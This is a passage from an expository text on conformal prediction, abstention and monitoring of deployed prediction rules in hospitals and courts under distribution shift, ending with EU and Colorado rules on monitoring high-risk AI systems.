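Ben-David and colleagues argue that a good assumption is one that an expert in the field can judge. Covariate shift comes closest to meeting this standard. A doctor may know that two hospitals measure blood pressure differently, or that one of them treats a condition more aggressively, and either would be a reason to doubt that covariate shift holds. But few doctors or judges could say whether *λ* is 0.04 or 0.4, or what value of *r* would cover next year's patients or defendants.

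## Prediction sets and abstention as limits on individual errors

A bound on average error gives a hospital an upper limit on how often a rule will be wrong, but the doctor still gets a single answer for each patient, with no sign of how far to trust it. Conformal prediction, a method introduced by Vladimir Vovk, replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list or range of possible outcomes. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome, and the developer chooses a target for it, such as 90%. When a set contains many outcomes, the doctor can see that the rule can't settle the case.

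### From past errors to a prediction set

*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) describes split conformal prediction, the most common version. The developer trains a rule on part of the data and sets other cases aside for calibration. The developer then applies the trained rule to each calibration case and scores its error, for example by the number of days between the predicted and actual length of a hospital stay. One of the larger scores becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every outcome that would score no higher than the threshold.

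With *n* calibration cases and a target of 1 − *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 90% target, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 4 days and the rule predicts a stay of 6 days, the prediction set runs from 2 to 10 days.

For diagnoses, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the rule gave to the true diagnosis. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for appendicitis, 35% for a stomach infection and 10% for something else gets a set containing the first two.

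The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set contains the true outcome whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The argument assumes nothing about the rule, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one, though a bad rule makes large errors and therefore gives wide sets.

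Exchangeability can fail without any distribution shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how long aircraft engines would last, using many readings from each engine. When they calibrated on engines not used in training, 95% prediction intervals covered 96% of readings from new engines. When they instead split each engine's readings between training and calibration, coverage fell to 90%, because errors on engines used in training were too small to represent errors on new ones. A hospital with records of several visits per patient should therefore split its data by patient.

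The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn, but a hospital has only one. With 99 calibration cases, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 999 cases by about one. Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, with many calibration cases, coverage falls below the target for about half of all possible samples. A developer who wants more assurance can set a higher target. With 1,000 calibration cases, a target of 93.9% ensures at least 90% coverage for 95% of samples.

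### Coverage for one person or group

Average coverage of 90% does not mean that the set has a 90% chance of being right for a particular patient. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that chance for every possible record. Suppose 8% of patients in intensive care die. A rule that always predicts survival has 92% coverage but misses every death.

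Developers can guarantee coverage within a group by calibrating that group separately. However, with a 90% target and fewer than nine calibration cases, the set has to include every outcome. A group that is harder to predict also gets larger sets, so two groups can have equal coverage while one receives far fewer clear answers.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested calibrating models that predict deaths in intensive care separately for each patient group. The study used 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and grouped patients by whether staff had recorded a certain measurement. With logistic regression and a single threshold, coverage in the worse-served group was on average 4.0 percentage points away from the 90% target. Separate thresholds for each group reduced this gap to 2.1 points. Setting a threshold for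 each outcome instead left the gap at 4.0 points, so reliable coverage of deaths does not ensure reliable coverage of each group.

These figures pool patients from all the test hospitals. When the researchers looked at hospitals individually, the benefit shrank for all three types of model, and for one of them separate calibration made coverage worse. As in the hiring audits, pooled results can hide local failures. A group with 95% coverage at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size meets a 90% target overall, but falls well short of it at the second hospital. A hospital that buys a rule with good pooled coverage for each group still needs to check coverage on its own patients.

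### How shift breaks the guarantee, and reweighting

Suppose the sets cover 95% of patients of a common type and 70% of patients of a rarer type. If 80% of patients are of the common type, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If the common type later makes up only 40% of the hospital's patients, overall coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. Coverage for each type is unchanged, and the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of patients, which is covariate shift.

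Label shift also changes overall coverage when coverage differs between outcomes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by varying how common each disease is in a test set. In the intensive-care example, if deaths rose from 8% to 20%, the coverage of "survives" would fall from 92% to 80%.

If the developer knows how the mix of patients has changed, reweighting the calibration cases can restore coverage. The common type has gone from 80% to 40% of patients, so each of its calibration cases gets a weight of 0.5. The rarer type has gone from 20% to 60%, so each of its cases gets a weight of 3. In a calibration set with 80 common cases and 20 rarer ones, the prediction sets at the old threshold contain the true outcome for 76 of the common cases, with a total weight of 38, and 14 of the rarer ones, with a total weight of 42. The covered cases therefore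 have a weight of 80 out of 100, so the developer raises the threshold until their weight reaches 90.

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed the general method in 2019. Let *w*(*x*) be how common the facts *x* are among new cases divided by how common they are among old ones. When a new patient with facts *x* arrives, calibration case *i* gets the share

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / [Σⱼ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)]

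The new patient's share is *w*(*x*) divided by the same total. Because nobody knows this patient's score yet, the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the cases at or below it have shares that add up to at least 1 − *α*. If every weight is 1 and there are 99 calibration cases, each share is 1/100 and the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

If the relevant facts are rare among the calibration cases, this method stops giving useful answers. Suppose the calibration weights add up to 100 and a new patient has a weight of 12. The patient's share of the total is 12/112, or 10.7%, which leaves 89.3% for the calibration cases, so no finite threshold reaches 90%. The prediction set then contains every outcome, which amounts to abstaining.

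Reweighting also lowers the effective sample size, commonly computed as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with 80 common and 20 rarer cases, it is 100²/(80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9) = 50, so the 100 weighted cases give about as much precision as 50 unweighted ones.

Large weights on a few people can weaken a guarantee less than earlier results implied. Pournaderi gives the example of a group that makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one, so its members get a weight of about 21. Earlier guarantees depended on the largest weight, so 10,000 calibration cases counted as only about 480. Pournaderi proves that, with a 95% target, the main term depends instead on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the largest weights. That average is 5.2 here, so by this measure the 10,000 cases count as about 1,900.

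### When the weights are estimates

Hospitals and courts rarely know the true weights, so a developer usually trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and converts its probabilities into weights. *COMPASS* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) used this approach to restore target coverage under covariate shift when measuring the size of skin lesions and other structures in medical images.

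There is a limit on the harm that wrong weights can do. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, gives the bound

coverage ≥ 1 − *α* − ½ · average |*w* − *ŵ*|

where *ŵ* is the estimated weight and the average is over the old population. In the example, suppose the developer thinks the new mix is 60/40 when it is really 40/60. The estimated weights are then 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 3, half the average difference is 0.2, and the guarantee drops from 90% to 70%. The actual loss would probably be much smaller. If the sets cover 96% of the common type and 81% of the rarer one, coverage is 90% on the mix the developer expected and 87% on the real one. Wrong weights do more harm the more coverage differs between the people they overcount and those they undercount.

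Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, address the additional problem that a hospital has only one calibration sample. Their method repeatedly gives the calibration cases random extra weights, to imitate other samples the hospital might have drawn, and finds the threshold each time. It then uses a threshold high enough for 95% of these draws. This is meant to keep the miss rate at or below 10% for at least 95% of calibration samples.

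In one simulation, ordinary reweighting had an average miss rate of 9.5%, within the 10% target, but exceeded the target for 43% of the samples. The new method exceeded it for 5%, with intervals about 22% longer. The researchers also predicted household wealth from satellite images in countries absent from the training data. On this task, the new method exceeded the target in 1.6% of tests, compared with 19% for ordinary reweighting and 26% to 29% for two methods that ignore the shift.

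More calibration data can make a method that ignores shift fail more often. In another of their simulations, one such method failed for 28% of samples with 10 calibration cases and for all samples with 250. The small samples sometimes produced a high enough threshold by chance, while the large ones gave a precise estimate of the threshold for the wrong population.

The new method still depends on good weights. In a test on images of clothing, it failed for 6.5% of samples when the classifier that estimated the weights was given several measures of the model's uncertainty. The failure rate rose to 28% when the classifier was given only the model's raw probabilities. The effective sample size stayed near 80% of the actual sample size, so the available diagnostics would not have alerted the developer.

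### Concept shift and the limits of unlabelled data

Reweighting by recorded facts does not correct for concept shift. Lou and Luo warn that every statistic computed without the new outcomes, including the effective sample size, can look normal even when the guarantee fails.

Choi studies a compromise, which allows concept shift of a limited form. The assumption is an exponential tilt, meaning that each combination of facts and outcome has become more or less common by a factor

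e^(*β* · *φ*(*x*, *y*))

The developer chooses the features *φ*, such as whether the outcome is positive, and the method estimates *β*. For each candidate *β*, it calculates the mix of records the new population would have, then keeps the *β* whose mix best matches the observed records. The method works without new outcomes, but only if the records carry information about the outcome. If illness has become more common but sick and healthy patients have identical records, the change cannot be detected from the records.

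The developer can use the estimated tilt to reweight the calibration cases, and also to adjust the model's predicted probabilities before scoring them. In a simulation that met all the assumptions, ordinary conformal prediction covered 75.5% of cases against a 90% target. Reweighting raised coverage to 90.4%, and adjusting the predictions as well gave 89.9% with sets about 30% shorter. When the facts carried no information about the shift in outcomes, coverage was 72.7% with reweighting alone and 49.3% with both.

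Choi found no consistent benefit from adding the adjustment on real data. In a gas identification task with sensors that drift over time, reweighting alone covered 91.1% of one later batch, and adjusting the predictions as well reduced this to 74.0%. When Choi trained on communities in three regions of the United States and predicted crime rates in the fourth, the adjustment lowered coverage in two regions without shortening the sets. Reweighting alone improved coverage in the West and the South, although every method still fell short of the target coverage in the South. The adjustment is thus hard to recommend, since a developer without new outcomes cannot reliably tell whether it will help.

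### Coverage as the shift becomes more severe

The October 2026 benchmark by Lawal and colleagues compares 12 methods of stating uncertainty, including four conformal ones, on seven engineering datasets. Under moderate shift, certain kinds of case become more common but all of them still occur in the training data. Under severe shift, the test cases lie outside the training range or come from a new regime, such as an engine fault the model has never seen. All methods aimed for 95% coverage. These are the average results for five of them:

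| Method | No shift | Moderate shift | Moderate shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost (decision trees that predict a range) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Deep ensemble (five neural networks combined) | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Conformal prediction with a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

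Without shift, all four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under severe shift, the 11 methods that never abstain averaged between 40% and 75%. The weighted method seems to have done much better, but it abstained on 85% of the severely shifted cases, including all of them on three of the seven datasets.

Decision trees give the same prediction for everything beyond the edge of their training data. Trees trained on buildings with windows on up to 25% of the relevant area predicted the same heating demand for buildings with 40%, although the real demand was higher, and their intervals covered only 2% to 4% of those buildings. A Gaussian process instead widens its intervals as cases get further from the training data. This raised its coverage, but on one dataset an early version's intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values, which would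 make them useless for a decision.

Concept shift reduced coverage less here than new kinds of cases did. Coverage averaged 81% on the two datasets where the link between inputs and outcome changed, and 46% on the five where models had to extrapolate. But concept shift can occur without warning. A Gaussian process calibrated on air-pollution sensors covered at least 93% of held-out hours from before December, but only 69% to 74% in each month from December to March.

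Engineering data are not a direct guide to patients or defendants, whose outcomes are usually less predictable even without shift. But *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, a 2026 evaluation of models for chronic kidney disease, reports an equally severe failure, with coverage of 22% to 25% instead of the target 90% on data from a new hospital.

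The same event can also affect similar rules very differently. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain tasks during the first months of COVID-19. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected shift in all eight but did not indicate which would have large coverage losses. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to lose more coverage, and a developer could check for this reliance before using them.

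### Adjusting the sets as outcomes arrive

If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, a developer can correct the sets without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference for this purpose in 2021. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, state its update rule:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

*α* is the target miss rate, *α*ₜ is the miss rate used to build the current set, and errₜ is 1 if that set missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. The step size *γ* controls how much each outcome changes *α*ₜ. With a 10% target and a *γ* of 0.05, each miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss. If the miss rate rises to 20%, *α*ₜ falls by 0.05 over every ten cases, and the sets keep growing until misses become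 rarer.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over *T* cases, *α*ₜ changes by *γT* times the difference between the target and the actual miss rate. This change cannot be large, because once *α*ₜ falls below 0, the sets contain every outcome and cannot miss, so it rises again, and once it exceeds 1, the sets are empty and always miss, so it falls. In the example, the actual miss rate after 1,000 cases must be within 1.9 percentage points of 10%, whatever shift occurs.

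This is again only an average, so the sets may often miss the true outcome in the weeks after a change and offset this later by being too large. All the misses may also fall on one group of patients.

The method also needs prompt outcomes. El Halabi and Brandt show that if each outcome arrives *τ* cases late, the updates split into *τ* separate, interleaved sequences. With a delay of 100 cases, each sequence has had only ten updates after 1,000 cases, and the same calculation then gives no guarantee. The practical effect of a delay depends on how long past errors stay informative. A delay of ten cases is minor if conditions change over hundreds of cases but serious if they change over five.

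A sepsis alert could receive outcomes within days, but a court that predicts reoffending over two years would be adjusting to the defendants of two years ago. With selective labels, some outcomes never arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) presents a method that chooses the cases for which to request an outcome. A hospital could use it to decide which patients should have a definitive test, but a court can't request outcomes for the defendants it detains. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers which predictions to track when an organisation lacks the resources to track them all. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises old predictions to try to keep outdated errors from slowing adaptation.

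### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Abstention means that a rule leaves some cases undecided and passes them to a professional. Prediction sets offer a simple way to choose those cases. If the set for a case contains only one outcome, the organisation acts on that outcome, and otherwise a professional decides.

The coverage target applies to all cases together, so accuracy can be lower among cases that receive a single answer. Suppose a rule predicts whether patients will develop a complication. For 60 of 100 patients, the prediction set contains both "yes" and "no", so it always includes the correct outcome. If overall coverage is 90%, the ten sets that exclude the correct outcome are all among the 40 patients with a single answer, and only 75% of those answers are correct. A hospital that expects 90% of them to be correct would rely on the rule too much.

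Researchers usually evaluate abstention by ranking cases from most to least confident and plotting accuracy on the answered cases against the share answered. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares this curve with the best possible one. A model that gets 80% of cases right would ideally answer those cases first, so its accuracy would be 100% until it had answered 80% of cases, and 89% when it had answered 90%. The closer the real curve is to the ideal one, the better the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes.

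A well-calibrated model may still fail to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. If a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which cases to send to a doctor. Useful abstention requires information that separates the cases the model is more likely to get wrong from the rest.

The benefit of abstention also depends on how well people handle the cases they receive. Suppose a model would be right about 800 of 1,000 cases if it decided them all. Instead, it answers 700 with 90% accuracy, getting 630 right, and passes on the other 300, of which it would have got 170 right. If professionals are right about 65% of those 300, the total rises to 825. If they are right about only half, it falls to 780, which is worse than letting the model decide every case. The cases passed on are often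 hard for people too, so accuracy on answered cases alone can make abstention look more helpful than it is. A high rate of abstention also saves little work, and Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting it as a drawback.

Abstention fails when a model is confidently wrong. In the kidney-disease evaluation, two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients at the new hospital, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Referring patients whose prediction sets contained more than one outcome would have sent almost nobody to a doctor. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar cases can also be confidently wrong, though on fewer cases. When Lawal and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on concrete older than any in the training data, it abstained on 97% of cases, and its prediction sets contained the true value in only 67% of the rest.

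An organisation can also misuse abstention deliberately. Rabanser shows that a developer can make a model artificially uncertain about chosen cases while keeping its overall accuracy high. A lender could use this to turn away certain applicants without recording a rejection by the model. As a defence, Rabanser proposes combining calibration checks with cryptographic proof that the organisation is running the model that was checked.

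## Detecting failure after deployment

Adaptive prediction sets adjust as outcomes arrive, but an organisation often has to decide whether to keep using a rule before it has many outcomes. Suppose a court's rule used to be wrong about 10% of released defendants and is now wrong about 15%. The court needs about 250 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it releases 50 defendants a month and counts reoffending over two years, the last of these outcomes arrives 29 months after the change. The court never observes whether the defendants it detains would have reoffended if released.

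Researchers have therefore looked for signs of failure in what an organisation has immediately, which is the new records and the rule's own predictions.

### Changed inputs and worse decisions

The simplest alarm compares new records with old ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, used a common measure, the population stability index (PSI). It sorts the old patients into groups, such as ten age bands, and checks what share of the new patients falls into each. If *p*ᵢ is the old share of group *i* and *q*ᵢ the new one,

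PSI = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) · ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

If the share of patients over 65 rises from 50% to 70%, the population stability index is 0.17. By convention, a value below 0.10 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a substantial shift.

Inputs can change without making decisions worse, so an alarm that reacts to any change in the inputs can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on each half-year up to the end of 2021. Performance hardly fell, even though this period included the first two years of COVID-19. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance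 clearly dropped.

Decisions can also get worse while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new treatment cuts the death rate among certain patients from 20% to 10%. Their records look the same as before, so the index is zero, but a rule that still predicts a 20% risk now overestimates it by ten percentage points. This is concept shift, and no method that uses only records and predictions can detect it, because neither has changed.

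### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M, a method meant to ignore harmless changes. It relies on underspecification. If many models that fit the old data also agree about the new cases, the old data probably determine the answer. If they disagree, some of them must be wrong, possibly including the deployed model.

The developer trains a neural network whose final layer has a range of plausible weights instead of fixed ones. Drawing weights from that range gives many slightly different versions of the model. The developer then takes a batch of old cases that were not used in training, compares 5,000 versions with the installed model, and records the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high that rate normally gets. After deployment, the monitor calculates the highest disagreement rate for each batch of new cases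 and raises an alarm if it exceeds, for example, the 90th percentile of the old values. If that percentile is 12%, a batch in which some version disagrees with the model on 17% of patients triggers an alarm.

The monitor works without outcome data, and the hospital doesn't have to keep the training data, which may be confidential. But at this setting about one batch in ten triggers an alarm even if nothing has changed, so a hospital that checks one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year.

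Versions that differ only in their final layer tend to give the same answer, so D3M draws each version's answer at random according to its probabilities. A version that gives a patient an 80% chance of survival will predict death one time in five. Much of the measured disagreement therefore reflects the model's own uncertainty, and D3M may miss a model that is confidently wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of the method with yes-or-no outcomes and no concept shift. If no rule that fits the old data disagrees with the model more often on the new cases, the false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. If the maximum disagreement does rise, the method almost certainly detects it, given enough new cases. The number needed grows in proportion to

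1/(*ξ* − 2*ε*)²

where *ξ* is the largest rise in disagreement for any such rule and *ε* is the model's error rate on old cases. If *ξ* is 30 percentage points, a model with a 10% error rate needs four times as many cases as one with a 5% error rate.

An inaccurate model can also hide the signal completely. Suppose one version disagrees with the model on 20% of old cases and 10% of new ones, while another disagrees on 2% of old cases and 15% of new ones. The maximum disagreement falls from 20% to 15%, so there is no alarm, and a larger batch would not help.

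These guarantees concern disagreement, not error. Without concept shift, a rise in the model's error rate implies more disagreement, because the model now differs more often from the true rule. But more disagreement does not necessarily mean more error. The paper states a condition under which it would, but two different populations can never meet that condition, because it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the distance between them, and the paper's own proof implies that the rise cannot exceed that distance. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model has become worse.

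In tests, D3M did best on microscope images of lymph nodes from a hospital that was missing from the training data. It detected the loss of accuracy in 89% of trials with 10 images and 99% with 50. Another test used a heart disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and applied to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. D3M detected the loss in 69% of trials with 50 patients, though this varied widely between runs, and in 99% with 200. A simple classifier that distinguishes the training patients from the new ones reached 98% with 50. On the records from seven hospitals, every method detected the change in patient age, and D3M's advantage was that it raised few alarms in years when performance didn't drop.

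These detection rates are probably optimistic. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the same shifts, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also reported only runs with a false alarm rate below 10%.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A hospital may want to know how accurate its model is now, not only whether something has changed. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates this from the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each of its answers. Suppose a model is correct on 90% of old cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If 78% of the new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

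Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence works if confidence falls as much as accuracy does, which concept shift prevents. Suppose the new records look just like the old ones, but the outcomes have reversed for a fifth of the cases. The model's confidence is unchanged, so estimated accuracy stays at 90%, while actual accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues tested how well ATC and nine other methods ranked models by their actual accuracy on new data. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. ATC scored 0.95 on artificially corrupted photographs, but 0.30 on lymph-node images and 0.05 on chest X-rays of women who were ill. On these X-rays, six of the ten methods had negative correlations, as low as −0.85, which means they tended to rank worse models higher. The only method that did well on the X-rays scored 0.78 there but −0.85 on online comments,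 so success on one dataset is a poor reason to trust a method on another.

Yu and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations cause many of these failures. Models trained on photographs of celebrities learn to associate blond hair with women, then classify with high confidence blond men as not blond. ATC would count most of those errors as correct answers.

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, blame the single threshold for some of ATC's errors. In their example, a model that sorts photographs of birds into two classes was often wrong about one class even when its confidence was high, but nearly always right about the other at a lower confidence. If one class becomes more common, a single threshold gives the wrong estimate. ALSA instead uses the model's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, and learns from old cases which combinations of scores go with correct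 answers. These are the average errors of the two methods' estimates, in percentage points:

| New data | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10C) | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Amazon reviews from a different mix of groups | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Office objects from a different image source | 41.6 | 7.8 |
| Scientific papers from later years | 25.3 | 1.3 |

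ATC was more accurate on some image datasets, but ALSA avoided ATC's very large errors. None of these tests involved patients or defendants. ALSA learns only from old cases, so it also fails under concept shift. Liu and colleagues accept that no method can be right under all conditions.

A small sample of true outcomes can correct such estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines such a sample with predictions for all the new cases. Suppose a model's estimated error rate is 22% for 5,000 new patients. Staff check the true outcomes for 100 of them, chosen at random, and find an error rate of 30%, whereas the estimate for those 100 was 20%. Adding the ten-point difference to the original 22% gives a corrected estimate of 32%. This method can detect concept shift, but only if the checked cases represent the rest,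 and selective labels often prevent that.

### Which groups suffer most, and why

Once outcomes are available, an organisation can look for the cause of a decline. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start by splitting the change in a rule's error rate into two parts:

*R*_new − *R*_old = (*R*_mix − *R*_old) + (*R*_new − *R*_mix)

*R*_mix is the error rate the rule would have if only the mix of cases had changed. Suppose a rule errs on 10% of common cases and 30% of rare ones, and 20% of cases are rare. Its error rate is 14%. If rare cases rise to half of all cases, *R*_mix is 20%. If the rule also begins to err on 40% of rare cases because their outcomes have changed, *R*_new is 25%. The changed mix accounts for six points of the 11-point increase, and the changed outcomes account for five.

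An average decline in performance can hide a much larger one in a particular group, so the SHIFT framework tests subgroups. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest increase in error that matter, such as 5% of cases and five percentage points. SHIFT uses part of the data to search for a group that exceeds these limits and the rest to test it, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real decline. It runs separate tests for changed inputs and changed outcomes.

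If either test finds a problem, a second stage tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain it. SHIFT flags every explanation that the data cannot rule out. A small dataset can rule out very little, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that the dataset is too small.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected a harmful change in inputs in 94% of datasets, but a harmful change in outcomes in only 56%. The better of two standard tests detected these changes in 46% and 26% of datasets.

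The researchers also moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall and by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as a possible explanation for both changed inputs and changed outcomes. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, changed inputs no longer caused a significant decline in any subgroup, so the problem was partly a data error and retraining would have been the wrong first response.

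In another test, a model of public health insurance coverage trained on data from Nebraska had an AUC of 0.69 when applied to people in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.73, while an update limited to the affected group and its demographic variables raised it to 0.75. The difference between the two updates could be due to chance, but full retraining made predictions worse for some people, which the targeted update mostly avoided.

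SHIFT needs outcomes from both populations, so it cannot give an early warning. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) attempts something similar without current outcomes by estimating how much performance each possible repair would recover.

### Recalibrating, retraining or switching off

Recalibration is the smallest change, because it adjusts a model's probabilities and leaves its ranking of patients alone. Wang and colleagues' model predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with sepsis and heart damage. They trained it on records from a Boston hospital and tested it on a second set from the same hospital and on patients in Nanjing, China. It overestimated the risk of death in both. They corrected each predicted risk *p* with the formula

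logit(*p*_adjusted) = −0.414 + 1.156 · logit(*p*)

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This lowers a predicted risk of 50% to about 40%. They derived the formula from the original Boston patients, so part of the overestimate existed before any shift, and an alarm that compares new data with old could not have revealed it.

In Nanjing, the correction reduced the Brier score (the average squared error) from 0.233 to 0.196. That is still worse than the 0.182 from giving every patient a 24% risk, which is about the share who died. The AUC stayed at 0.76, so the model ranked patients fairly well even though its probabilities were of little use. A correction based on Nanjing's own patients would probably work better, although with only 67 deaths it would be imprecise.

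Retraining can also repair the ranking, but it needs new outcomes, and the model's predictions may have changed those outcomes. Suppose 40% of patients with certain readings would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model's alerts prompt staff to treat these patients early, and only 10% develop sepsis. A model retrained on these records would rate the readings as low risk, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia records. If staff relied on it and stopped treating such patients early, the sepsis rate would return to 40%.

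A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts death. If doctors treat a patient less aggressively because the predicted risk is high, the patient may die as a result, and the death then enters the training data as a correct prediction. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier research that found routine updating can make models worse in such settings, a particular concern in healthcare.

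*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that repeated retraining need not amplify a model's influence without limit, as some researchers fear it will. In the paper's mathematical model, retraining favours the factors in outcomes that do not depend on the predictions, even when these factors are weaker than the predictions' own influence. Earlier work had also shown that retraining stabilises if that influence is small.

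Repeatedly retraining a model can lead it to settle on a misleading number. Suppose a patient's risk without any prediction is 40%, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the actual risk by half a point. A prediction of 40% lowers the risk to 20%. The next model, trained on that outcome, predicts 20%, which leads to less care and a risk of 30%. Later models approach 26.7%, where predictions match outcomes exactly, so a calibration check would not reveal a problem. But 26.7% is the risk with the extra care, and a doctor who reads it as the risk without that care will underestimate the danger.

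A hospital can measure this effect by hiding the score in a randomly chosen share of cases, as the Dane County bail trial did, though those patients lose any benefit of the alert. It can also run the model on every patient without showing staff the scores. The predictions then can't influence treatment, so the outcomes from that period are safer to use for retraining.

Switching a model off makes sense when its errors are serious and a repair would take too long, as the University of Michigan decided with its sepsis alert in April 2020. The benefit to patients depends on how well staff do without the model. An alarm from an unreliable monitor is therefore a good reason to check a sample of a useful model's recent decisions, but a weak one for suspending the model.

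### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. They must also suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

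These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement covers systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready before companies must comply.

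In the United States, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law before the original had much effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights, when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the company xAI delays it. The new law drops the earlier requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).
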